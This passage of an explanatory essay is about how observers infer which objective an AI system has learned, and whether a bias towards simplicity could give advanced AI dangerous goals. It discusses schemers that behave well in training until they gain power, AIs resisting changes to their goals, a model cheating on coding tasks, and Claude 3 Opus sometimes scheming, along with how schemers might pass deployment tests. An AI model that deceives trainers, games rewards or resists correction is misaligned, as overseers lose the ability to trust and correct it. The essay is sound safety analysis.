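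This evidence comes from only two models, and six random versions of each give only a rough average. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled errors alone produced about half of the real shift. The same explanation also may not apply to the much larger falls in refusal that Kadadekar measured. A model that writes as well as before but stops refusing looks more like one that has switched rules, and Kadadekar didn't test whether random errors of the same size would have the same effect.

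Kadadekar found that the direction linked to refusal in the models' internal activity hardly changed after compression (cosine similarity above 0.97). Fu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly using the internal activity of a 4-bit Llama model. Compression had left this information in place, so any fault probably lay in how the models used it. This fits damage somewhat better than a switch to a new rule, but it doesn't rule out a switch, because a model can represent a distinction without acting on it.

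The varied results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that compression generally makes models' behaviour less aligned. Depending on the model and format, refusals fell, rose or stayed the same, and toxicity fell while some kinds of bias rose. But none of these studies compressed a model that had learned one of two known rules, such as colour or shape in the coloured-digit experiment, and checked which rule it followed afterwards.

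Distillation could more easily replace one rule with another, because it involves new training. Von Rad and colleagues found that a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B kept 92% of the original's knowledge score but only 47% of its reasoning score. They didn't test which cues the distilled model relied on. Suppose the shop used only the old messages to distill a refund assistant that had correctly learned to recognize faults. The student could match almost all of its teacher's decisions by learning the word rule instead.

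## How can an observer tell which objective a system has learned?

A distilled refund assistant that matches its teacher on the old messages could be following the word rule or the fault rule. Bayes' rule shows why more messages of the same kind won't help the shop find out. If A and B are two candidate objectives, then

P(A | behaviour) / P(B | behaviour) = P(A) / P(B) × P(behaviour | A) / P(behaviour | B)

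If A and B lead to the same action in every training situation, they predict the observed behaviour equally well and the last fraction is 1. Even after a million messages, the observer's odds are still P(A) / P(B), the odds before seeing any behaviour. An obvious way to set those odds is to favour the simpler objective.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simplicity isn't enough. They were thinking of machines that watch people and try to work out what they want. Because people make systematic mistakes, such a machine has to infer two things at once. One is the reward R, which gives a value to each action in each situation. The other is the planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The machine observes only the resulting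 policy π, which is what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

We can split up the refund assistant's behaviour in the same way. Suppose it pays exactly when a message contains "broken". At least four pairs produce this policy:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for a decision that matches the item's true condition, otherwise 0 | Seeks the highest reward, but treats an item as faulty only if the message says "broken" |
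| 1 for following the word rule, otherwise 0 | Chooses the action with the highest reward |
| −1 for following the word rule, otherwise 0 | Chooses the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 for everything | Follows the word rule whatever the reward is |

All four refuse the customer with the split zip. This refusal is a mistake for the first pair and a success for the second. More test messages can't help, because the pairs agree on every possible message, not just those in training.

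The pairs make the same predictions about this assistant, but their predictions differ if the shop improves the planner, for example by adding a better language model. The first pair then predicts refunds for split zips, while the second predicts more refusals. The choice between them matters even more for a machine that infers a person's reward and pursues it on their behalf, because if it got the sign wrong, it would work towards the opposite of what the person wanted.

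Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy, so no planner-reward pair can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. A short instruction, such as "choose the action with the highest reward", can turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table, so these pairs are close to the minimum length. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little length.

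Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is longer than these artificial ones, but they give only qualitative reasons. A reasonable pair must specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational. They conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want and how they reason, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation.

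One critic has replied that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, may be sufficient. If a person's behaviour really comes from a planner and a reward, describing those two could be the shortest way to describe the policy, even if that description is long. The artificial pairs start from the policy and add an instruction, so they would be slightly longer. The critic adds that the argument against Occam's razor would also count against physics. Somebody could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists every event in history, yet physicists still use simplicity to find real laws.

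Defenders of the original argument answer that dividing behaviour into aims and mistakes requires more than predicting it. The reasonable pair contains information about which actions are mistakes, and nobody has found a short way to derive that information from the policy.

The reply works against the claim that the reasonable pair must be less probable than its rivals, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. It is weaker against the pair with reversed signs. If the reversal adds 5 bits, and each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, the original is only 32 times as probable. Measuring complexity in a different programming language could remove that advantage.

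### The observer's own compression

An observer who summarises a system's behaviour as an objective is also compressing it, and loses information if the summary leaves out exceptions. Suppose the summary "it pays people who write 'broken'" takes 100 bits to state, plus an extra 0.1 bits per test message to describe the assistant's behaviour, while a full account of the assistant's rule takes 600 bits and needs no extra bits. With fewer than 5,000 test messages, the summary gives the shorter total description, even though the full account is correct. An objective may therefore look simple because the observer has run too few tests.

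The way an observer asks about a model's objectives can make them look simpler than they are. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses a language model to study how another model's answers change during training. The prompt asks for a set number of distinct objectives that the model "appears to be optimizing for", each understandable to a typical person. This makes the results easy to read, but it encourages a short list of separate aims even if what the model has learned doesn't divide so neatly.

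### Two reporters with the same training answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which a system may have learned either to report the truth or to report what a person would believe. In its hypothetical example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a complicated security system. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. But putting a fake picture in front of the camera can look as good as protecting the diamond.

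To forecast the fake video, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions about what is really happening. People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would get all of those right: a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person who watched the video would believe. If a thief leaves no visible trace, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

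The two have the same training loss when people's answers are correct. When people make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

A penalty on complexity could favour the translator when the predictor is small and the simulator when the predictor is large. The translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor's state, but its length can grow with the predictor, especially if the predictor uses unfamiliar concepts. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, for example, the translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. The simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world and a method for reasoning with it, but its length depends only on that human model.

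Penalizing computing time has a similar weakness. The translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed, while the simulator must reproduce the human's reasoning. But if that reasoning is easy for the training questions, reproducing it may take less computing time than searching an enormous predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising because harder training questions might restore the translator's advantage.

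The Alignment Research Center, which developed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which was to compress the predictor's state in the hope of discarding the information a reporter needs to guess what people will believe. But the best compression might itself simulate a person. It could keep only the distinctions that mean something to people and encode them according to what a person would expect, which would build in the person's errors. It isn't clear that any compressor could do this efficiently, and the center expects that in practice the best one would partly translate the predictor's state and partly simulate a person.

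These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of any plausible situation in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. Their argument still shows that the truthful reporter isn't necessarily the simpler one, and that which of the two is simpler can change as the predictor grows.

### Breaking correlations

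The most direct test is to create situations in which the candidate objectives would lead to different actions, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model a text map of a small maze and told it to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. This is evidence against objectives tied to the layout, such as heading for one corner.

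In some mazes, the model needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. Of its few unnecessary or mistaken moves, 75% were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The rotated mazes could not have revealed this because they contained no keys, and in general a test can rule out only the objectives that its designers thought to distinguish.

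A surprising action can also come from an unexpected belief. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example of a medical AI whose objective is already known. It chooses between treatments A and B, which produce good outcomes for 40% and 60% of patients, respectively. Then it has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease match all the earlier data but lead to opposite choices:

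| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the drug, one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the drug, the other model | 80% | 40% | A |

The earlier data limit B's advantage in the new patients to between −40 and +80 percentage points, which leaves the choice open. In other cases, such limits are narrow enough to rule out some choices. The problem is harder if observers know neither the system's objective nor its beliefs, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

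It is even harder to tell which objective a system has learned if the system can detect tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that, under certain assumptions, passing a finite set of tests shows only that a system's policy belongs to a group of policies that behave alike on those tests.

### Scrambling one feature

Observers can also scramble one cue and leave the rest of the input unchanged, as researchers did with the stacked digits and photographs. If the output changes, the system was using that cue, but if it stays the same, the system may have ignored the cue or relied on another one instead. For example, a refund assistant that pays for messages containing either "broken" or "faulty" would still pay if "broken" were removed from a message containing both words.

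Scrambling also depends on which features the observer chooses. For instance, comparing colour with shape was misleading for many of the agents trained to reach a yellow line. Even identifying the right cue doesn't establish the objective. A system that relies on the word "broken" might be using it as evidence of a fault or rewarding the word itself.

### Looking inside

A system's internal activity can help an observer distinguish mistaken beliefs from different goals. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to decode a map of the maze from the language model's internal activity. The probe identified the contents of squares with about 70% accuracy and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the decoded map. Some of these matches could be chance,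 since there were only four possible moves, but the result suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the maze rather than a different goal.

To check whether the model used this map to make its choices, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the model or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing the activity in one layer, at the text positions where the probe had read the map, didn't affect the model's choices. The choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at certain other positions.

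Even complete access to a network may leave more than one explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Many different parts of this network could do the computation perfectly alone. Two different algorithms matched the whole network perfectly when the researchers intervened on its internal activity. Having several explanations may not matter if they make the same predictions, but an observer who found one could easily have stopped looking before finding the others.

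In larger models, the evidence is often hard to interpret. The AI company Anthropic built AuditBench, a set of 56 language models fine-tuned to show 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and used AI agents to investigate them. Tools for looking inside the models helped mainly in the easier cases. Some tools produced accurate evidence, but the agents often failed to infer the right hypothesis from it.

### One objective or many habits

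A system may not have a single objective to find. Training might leave it with many habits, each tied to the circumstances in which it was useful. The behavioural selection model, an account of which motivations training favours, allows for this. Some experiments hint at it too. In CoinRun, for example, a single training run produced two different proxies. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to the key could be another habit of this kind. The critic of Armstrong and Mindermann suspects that the simplest explanation of human behaviour also has many parts, in which case people would have to argue about which to respect as goals and which to correct as mistakes.

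An observer can look for a single objective by checking whether the same preferences predict a system's choices in new situations. Brown and Young's agents did fairly well on this test, but the test involved only choices between two objects, so the agents could still have had different habits in other kinds of situation. An observer can make a list of habits fit any behaviour by adding to it, so the list explains little unless it predicts when each habit will appear. If the refund assistant had learned one habit for kettles and another for clothes, the shop would have to test them separately, because the assistant's decisions about kettles would be a poor guide to its decisions about split zips.

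## Would a preference for simplicity give an advanced AI a dangerous goal?

A refund assistant that follows the word rule costs the shop money, but it doesn't make plans. Several writers argue that a preference for short rules could lead a much more capable system to skilfully pursue a goal that people never intended. Experiments support some steps in these arguments, such as the claim that small networks are biased towards simple functions. The steps about goals rely almost entirely on reasoning, because nobody knows how to measure the complexity of an advanced AI's goals.

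### Learned optimizers and proxy goals

Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with systems that search. They call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it searches among possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective inside it. Programmers wrote the search procedures of the best-known chess programs by hand, but a mesa-optimizer would learn to search during training. Part of their argument runs as follows:

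1. Training favours systems with short descriptions.
2. A method of searching for good actions can be shorter than a list of the right action for every situation, so training may produce a mesa-optimizer.
3. Many objectives lead to good behaviour in training, and some of them are probably simpler than the intended one.
4. Training may therefore produce a mesa-optimizer that pursues one of these simpler proxies.

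They illustrate the step about search with a maze. The route through one long maze takes many bits to describe, because the description has to include every turn. A general method for finding paths has a much shorter description. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a system that can solve any maze, even if it was trained on only one.

Varied training should also favour search. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options that remain. In their simplified model, the total optimization behind the system's behaviour in each situation is

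(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the amount of optimization that training performs, and N is the number of situations that each need a different behaviour. x is the amount of optimization that the trained system performs in each situation, and f(x) is the part of P needed to build a system that can do this. An extra bit of x is worthwhile if it takes fewer than N bits of P. If it takes 50 bits, it is worthwhile with 100 situations but not with 20.

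Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an analogy for the step about proxies. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people mostly want things like food, company and freedom from pain. Nothing early humans saw or felt revealed DNA, so they could have wanted to spread their genes only if they were born with some model of it. A desire for food takes less to specify because the senses supply most of the information. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy fails when examined closely. One difference is that the instructions for the brain have to fit into DNA, while gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, so the pressure to compress may be weaker in a network.

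One critic doubted that proxies would be simpler than the intended objective. A varied environment may require many proxies and rules for trading them off, and together these could take longer to describe than the objective they replace. Human desires, for example, include status and a faithful partner, which are hard to specify. A defender answered that the intended objective would have to be the simplest of all those that fit the training data, which is unlikely when there are so many candidates. The two broadly agreed that a preference for short descriptions can help, because fewer proxies fit as the data covers more situations. A preference for fast computation discourages search, but if a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, it favours ready-made proxies over working out what serves the intended objective.

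Gradient descent might also fail to find a mesa-optimizer, however short its description. A search procedure may improve performance only once most of its parts work, so gradient descent may not build the first few. The short formula x₁x₂x₃ is hard to learn for a similar reason. Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical considerations rather than examples, and wrote in 2019 that systems at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Elliott and colleagues' mouse later learned the simpler policy of heading for the corner, but it could do that without searching for a plan.

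### Good behaviour for strategic reasons

A proxy such as the word rule survives training because it usually gives the right answer. A goal unrelated to the task could also survive if the system understood that it was in training. Suppose a far more capable refund assistant wanted as many kettles as possible to exist. It might realise that the shop would retrain it if it made bad decisions, and so grant and refuse refunds exactly as the clerk did until it had enough power to make kettles. AI safety researchers call such a system a schemer.

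The simplicity argument for expecting schemers has these steps:

1. A schemer can earn a high reward with almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well in training.
2. Other systems need a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.
3. The simplest goal that makes a system scheme is therefore probably simpler than the simplest goal that makes it behave well for other reasons.
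4. Training favours simpler systems, so it favours schemers.

If this is right, more data of the same kind won't help. A successful schemer makes no extra errors in training, so the intended goal never becomes the better choice.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considers two meanings of "simpler." One is that a shorter program could do what the network does, but program length depends on the programming language. The other is that the network uses fewer parameters. Carlsmith mostly uses the second because parameters are a limited resource, and a system that uses fewer to represent its goal has more left for earning reward.

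People sometimes call a hypothesis simple when they mean that it is probable. In a town of a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Likewise, "training produces some schemer" might be probable because there are many possible schemers, even if each one is complicated. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the claim that a particular schemer has a simpler algorithm.

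Carlsmith also points out that one explanation for simplicity bias doesn't apply as well to goals. A preference for simple rules helps a system predict the world because many real patterns are simple. But unless there are objective moral facts, there is no true goal for a system to discover, so a simple goal has no similar advantage.

### How much would a simpler goal save?

To estimate the saving, Carlsmith imagines a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters. If a schemer's goal took only one parameter, having that goal instead of honesty would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

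Even this probably overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. Every system in the comparison needs the concept, so a simpler goal can save only on the extra machinery that turns a concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that someone who understands both needs more mental machinery to pursue it than to pursue pleasure.

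We can estimate how many parameters a simpler goal could save by assuming that a model gives each concept a numerical label and stores the label of its goal. Labels of 50 bits can distinguish 2^50 concepts, or about a million billion. If each bit takes one parameter and the intended goal has a label of average length, a schemer's goal can save at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith doubts that real networks store goals this way, so the estimate mainly shows how small the advantage could be.

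The experiments on emergent misalignment give some support to the idea that reusing a concept matters more than learning it, since harmful behaviour may have spread so easily because the models already represented harmful characters. By the same reasoning, an intended goal could be easy to adopt for a model that already represents it well. None of these experiments compared how easily models adopt different long-term goals.

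The simplicity argument also has the strange implication that, if training strongly favours simple goals and nothing else about it matters, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. This might be something like "maximize hydrogen", even if training was about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. A defender of the argument could say that training makes some concepts easier to use as goals because they come up often. But the intended goal and the reward also come up often, so they would become easier to use too.

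Strong pressure towards simplicity could remove the motive for scheming. A schemer behaves well partly to stop training from changing its goal, but good behaviour won't protect that goal if training will keep simplifying it anyway.

### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has to do extra work that a system that just wants to do the task can skip. It has to figure out that behaving well serves its goal, and then keep checking whether to stop behaving well. The checks may be difficult, because developers can stage false opportunities to misbehave. If it also sabotages its work during training, it has to hide what it did and keep its story consistent.

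Carlsmith compares this extra computation with the parameters saved by a simpler goal. If a 1,000-layer network can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and uses ten of them to decide to behave well, it has used 0.1% of the computation available for earning reward. By the higher estimate, a simpler goal saves a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. Carlsmith concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the saving from the simpler goal.

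This comparison assumes that losing a given share of computation hurts performance about as much as losing the same share of parameters. Nobody has measured that tradeoff for scheming, and Carlsmith describes the calculation as "very initial and hazy". A system with a memory could decide once to behave well and store the conclusion. Training may also be too imprecise for either difference to affect the result, since choices such as when to stop training could matter far more.

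The extra reasoning that scheming requires may matter even less for models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* suggests that it hardly matters for systems like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The essay predicts that if such a model initially began its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, training would not remove the passage, even with a mild penalty for length. Researchers could test this by training a model to write such a passage and then continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning.

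### Would greater intelligence simplify an AI's goals?

Another argument predicts that goals will become simpler as systems become more intelligent. An alignment researcher set it out in 2024 as an attempt to reconstruct the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, without endorsing it. It has four steps, each with an objection:

| Step | Objection |
|---|---|
| More intelligent systems compress their representations more | Highly compressed knowledge can be slow to use |
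| This applies to goals as well as beliefs | Reality constrains beliefs much more than goals |
| The simplest goals add up many separate parts and apply everywhere | What counts as simple depends on a system's concepts |
| Goals therefore move towards the simplest ones | Developers, or the AI itself, may prevent this |

The researcher raised all of these objections except the one about a system's concepts, which came from a critic.

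Some goals let a system score each part of the world separately and add up the scores. Counting paperclips works like this, but judging a garden doesn't, because its beauty depends on how the plants go together. A goal with narrow scope, such as making as many paperclips as possible in this room, may take longer to define than making them everywhere, because the system has to know exactly where the room ends. By this argument, goals would therefore approach something like filling the universe with a tiny pattern that means nothing to people. Its author calls such claims about the simplicity of goals "inherently very vague and speculative".

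Training might do little to stop this process. If a system already behaves well for strategic reasons, its behaviour hardly depends on its goal, so pressure towards simplicity could change the goal without lowering the reward. The researcher compares simplifying a goal to the range of views among utilitarians, some of whom value a long list of things, others only satisfied preferences, and others only pleasure. The most extreme want to fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

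The objection about speed is that a system can have compressed knowledge and still keep the details. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution could in principle forget many facts about animals and work them out again when needed, but in practice remembering them is far more useful. The theory organizes the ranger's knowledge without shrinking it. The researcher therefore weakened the claim about compression to say that more intelligent systems organize their knowledge around more basic principles.

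Even if an AI's beliefs become simpler, its goals might not. Short scientific laws are useful because they match the world, but a goal doesn't have to match anything. An AI could have an elegant theory of physics and still want something complicated. The researcher answers that a system with many conflicting goals will struggle to act consistently, especially in situations its old concepts don't cover. It could settle each new case arbitrarily, but the description of its goals would then keep getting longer. A principle that covered all the cases would make its goals simpler.

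The last objection is that developers or the AI itself may stop its goals from changing. Developers would try to do this with methods such as examining the system's internal activity. The AI would also have a reason to resist, because changing its goals would make its current ones less likely to be achieved. It might even accept being less intelligent to keep them. But keeping the current goals protects people only if those goals are good, and an AI could defend a complicated harmful goal just as firmly.

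The critic's objection about concepts is that a goal's description can get shorter while the goal stays the same. For example, a system that has to choose a number from 1 to 10 might want 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Once it learns the concept of an even number, it can store that goal as "choose an even number". The description is shorter, but the system makes the same choices. On this view, better concepts could shorten the description of every goal without turning any of them into a desire for tiny patterns.

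The researcher replied that some goals can't survive a change of concepts. A person who believes the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. After learning that the earth is round, they could preserve the original goal only by imagining a world with different physics, which would take a very long description. Adopting a related goal, such as going into space or reaching the poles, would be simpler. The researcher expects a similar but weaker effect when concepts are messy rather than mistaken. Air is about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen, so a goal that involves air has to specify how far the mixture can vary before it stops being air.

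Both examples are convincing, so much depends on which one human concerns resemble. The rule "pay when the item is faulty" seems closer to the even numbers, because learning more physics gives the shop no reason to stop distinguishing faulty kettles from working ones. Concepts such as fairness or wellbeing may have harder edge cases. Another critic observed that dogs are more intelligent than single-celled organisms and seem to have more complex goals, and that humans have more complex goals still. Intelligence can give a system many more things to want, even if it also lets the system represent some things more briefly.

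Some evidence supports the first step in the table. Conklin and colleagues found that the larger OLMo2 models discarded information about their input late in training. But they studied how the models compress text and didn't measure goals. Some people who fear advanced AI think simplicity isn't essential to the danger. One commenter wrote that an AI's goals could be far more complicated than human ones and still contain nothing that people value.

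### Counting goals

The counting argument for scheming is that far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave well for other reasons, so without evidence that training avoids schemers, we should expect to get one. This argument doesn't depend on simplicity. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize.

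They use an experiment in which a network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 examples. The number of functions that get all the training examples right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to almost all new problems. If training chose among them at random, the network would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting a new sum right. Real networks do learn to add, even though bad solutions are within reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, and these were usually close in parameter space to the solutions that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while nearby bad solutions stayed below 53%.

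Defenders of counting answer that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or parameter settings instead of functions, because many programs or settings can produce the same function. Suppose every program has 100 bits, but a simple function uses only 20 of them and a complex one uses 60. The other bits can take any value, so there are 2^80 programs for the simple function and 2^40 for the complex one, a ratio of about a trillion to one. Counting this way predicts that networks will generalize. Measurements support this. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* found that overfitted networks occupied less volume in parameter space.

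This answers the comparison with overfitting, but it doesn't show that schemers take up more volume in parameter space. Nobody has counted the parameter settings that produce schemers in a large model. One defence of the counting argument is that a system with an unspecified goal has a shorter description than a system with the goal of being helpful. If random bits then fill in the goal, it will almost certainly be something other than helpfulness. On this view, the counting and simplicity arguments are two versions of the same argument, and both assume that a network stores its goal in a separate place that training can leave random.

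A sceptic compared the argument with estimating the bias of a coin. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all possible values of its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The sceptic also pointed to CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels made agents much less likely to run past it, even though a huge number of strange goals would also fit those levels. Defenders reply that this evidence doesn't apply to schemers, because a schemer behaves well in every training situation whatever its goal is, which the CoinRun agents weren't capable of doing.

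*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox to explain why the choice of what to count matters. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line drawn across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. The puzzle has no answer until we specify how the line is chosen. Likewise, the share of goals that are dangerous depends on whether we count sentences, programs or settings of a network's weights.

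A critic commented below the essay that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting. The essay's author replied that most possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet natural selection often produced legs. The outcome depends on how strongly the process selects for a property, and nobody knows how hard it is to select for AIs that don't harm people. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but the evidence is weaker the less the counting method resembles how developers train AI.

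Carlsmith takes most seriously a weaker version of the counting argument, which says that there seem to be many ways for a system to be a schemer and still earn a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith sees this as a reason for uncertainty rather than a prediction that training will produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope say the weaker version would also have predicted overfitting.

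Belrose and Pope also give reasons to think that training works against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes slowly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour suddenly when it notices a chance to take control. Scheming also requires chains of reasoning, which may be hard for networks that behave like collections of shallower ones. Experiments support the tendency towards slowly changing functions well, but how it applies to scheming is less clear. A schemer pursues the same goal throughout, so the abrupt change may be only in its outward behaviour. Reasoning models can also write out long chains of reasoning instead of fitting them into one pass through the network. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much more confident than this evidence justifies.

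### Does an AI have a separate goal?

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" that could hold any goal while the rest of the system stays the same. A planner that works for every possible goal takes a lot of resources to maintain, and training usually does better by specializing the whole network for its tasks. They think a network learns many habits, and that a goal is just a convenient way for people to summarize them.

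They argue that even knowing a system's explicit internal objective may not help much in predicting what it does. Imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many treatment plans, estimates each plan's chance of leading to a lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a huge number of plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the estimate, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That would be a serious failure, but not a clever plan to avoid lawsuits, and the system probably wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital to cancel all surgery. The example is less convincing for a system that can plan its own actions and understands what its objective refers to.

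Belrose and Pope compare the question with a puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at both flies and small black dots, which are usually the same thing in its natural environment. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which of them the frog was really aiming at. Belrose and Pope think there is no such fact, and that training only needs to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. For the refund assistant, the problem then becomes anticipating those situations, since a split zip was unlikely to come up before the shop sold clothes.

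### Selection by behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) combines these arguments without assuming that an AI has one goal. It treats an AI's decisions as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the AI does. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that training rewards. Its chance of dominating also depends on a prior, which covers everything apart from reward that makes some patterns more likely than others.

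Three kinds of motivation could earn the highest possible reward in a simple version of the model. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself or something closely tied to it. A schemer wants something it can get only if training preserves its influence. The third is a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing software tests and pleasing whoever grades the answers. Since all three can earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on the prior.

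| Part of the prior | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Reward-seeking or scheming over a patchwork, because one general motivation may need fewer parameters |
| Number of possible goals | Scheming over reward-seeking |
| Speed | A patchwork over reward-seeking, and reward-seeking over scheming |
| Loss of unused abilities | Reward-seeking over scheming, if the system never acts on its long-term goal in training |
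| Pretraining and developers' instructions | The intended motivation, if these make it prominent |

Simplicity is therefore only one of several considerations. It also works differently here than in the argument for scheming, which compares one goal with another, while this model compares a single general motivation with a collection of specific ones. The essay doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, so it leaves open which would outweigh the others.

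The intended motivation may also earn less reward than its rivals if the reward is flawed, for example because the shop's clerk skips some inspections. This could happen even if caring about faults were the simplest motivation available.

Testing after training adds another round of selection. Developers can credibly offer a model a high reward for harmful behaviour, and a reward-seeker should accept, which would expose it. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because accepting could prevent its deployment. Rejecting models that fail such tests could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave the more competent schemers, unless developers have other ways to detect them.

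Some evidence suggests that the prior matters a lot in current models. Many seem to finish reinforcement learning without discovering ways to cheat that would have earned more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. Researchers at Anthropic also found a model that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation, which looks more like a mix of context-specific behaviours than the pursuit of a single goal.

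Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, sometimes schemed to protect animal welfare in situations that involved animals, and to protect its long-term harmlessness in some others. Both are recognizable human concerns, unlike maximizing hydrogen. This is only one model, and it rarely schemed, but its goals seem to have come from what it learned in training rather than from a search for the shortest possible goal.

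The behavioral selection model may be less useful if motivations depend heavily on the order in which a system learns them. For example, an AI that gets caught cheating early in training might never try again, even if a subtler method would have earned more reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) identifies a more important omission, which is how an AI's own reflection could change what it wants. An AI that noticed its drives were in conflict might replace them with one simple principle, as the argument about compression predicts. It might also decide to keep them all, as many people do.

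## What makes a system keep the intended, more complex solution?

In the formula L + N × D, a simple rule gives a lower total when it saves more bits in L than its errors add through N × D. Designers can increase the penalty for those errors or make the intended rule easier to learn. They can also change which solutions are available in training, by blocking some or by training several models that have to differ from each other.

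### Training where the rules disagree

The shop can make the word rule fail more often in training by adding messages about split zips. Moving the coin in 2% of levels worked in CoinRun, but a larger share is sometimes needed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varies the share of training levels in which the true goal and a stand-in call for different behaviour, using three small maze games. In two of the games, ordinarily trained agents pursued the stand-in unless at least about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough.

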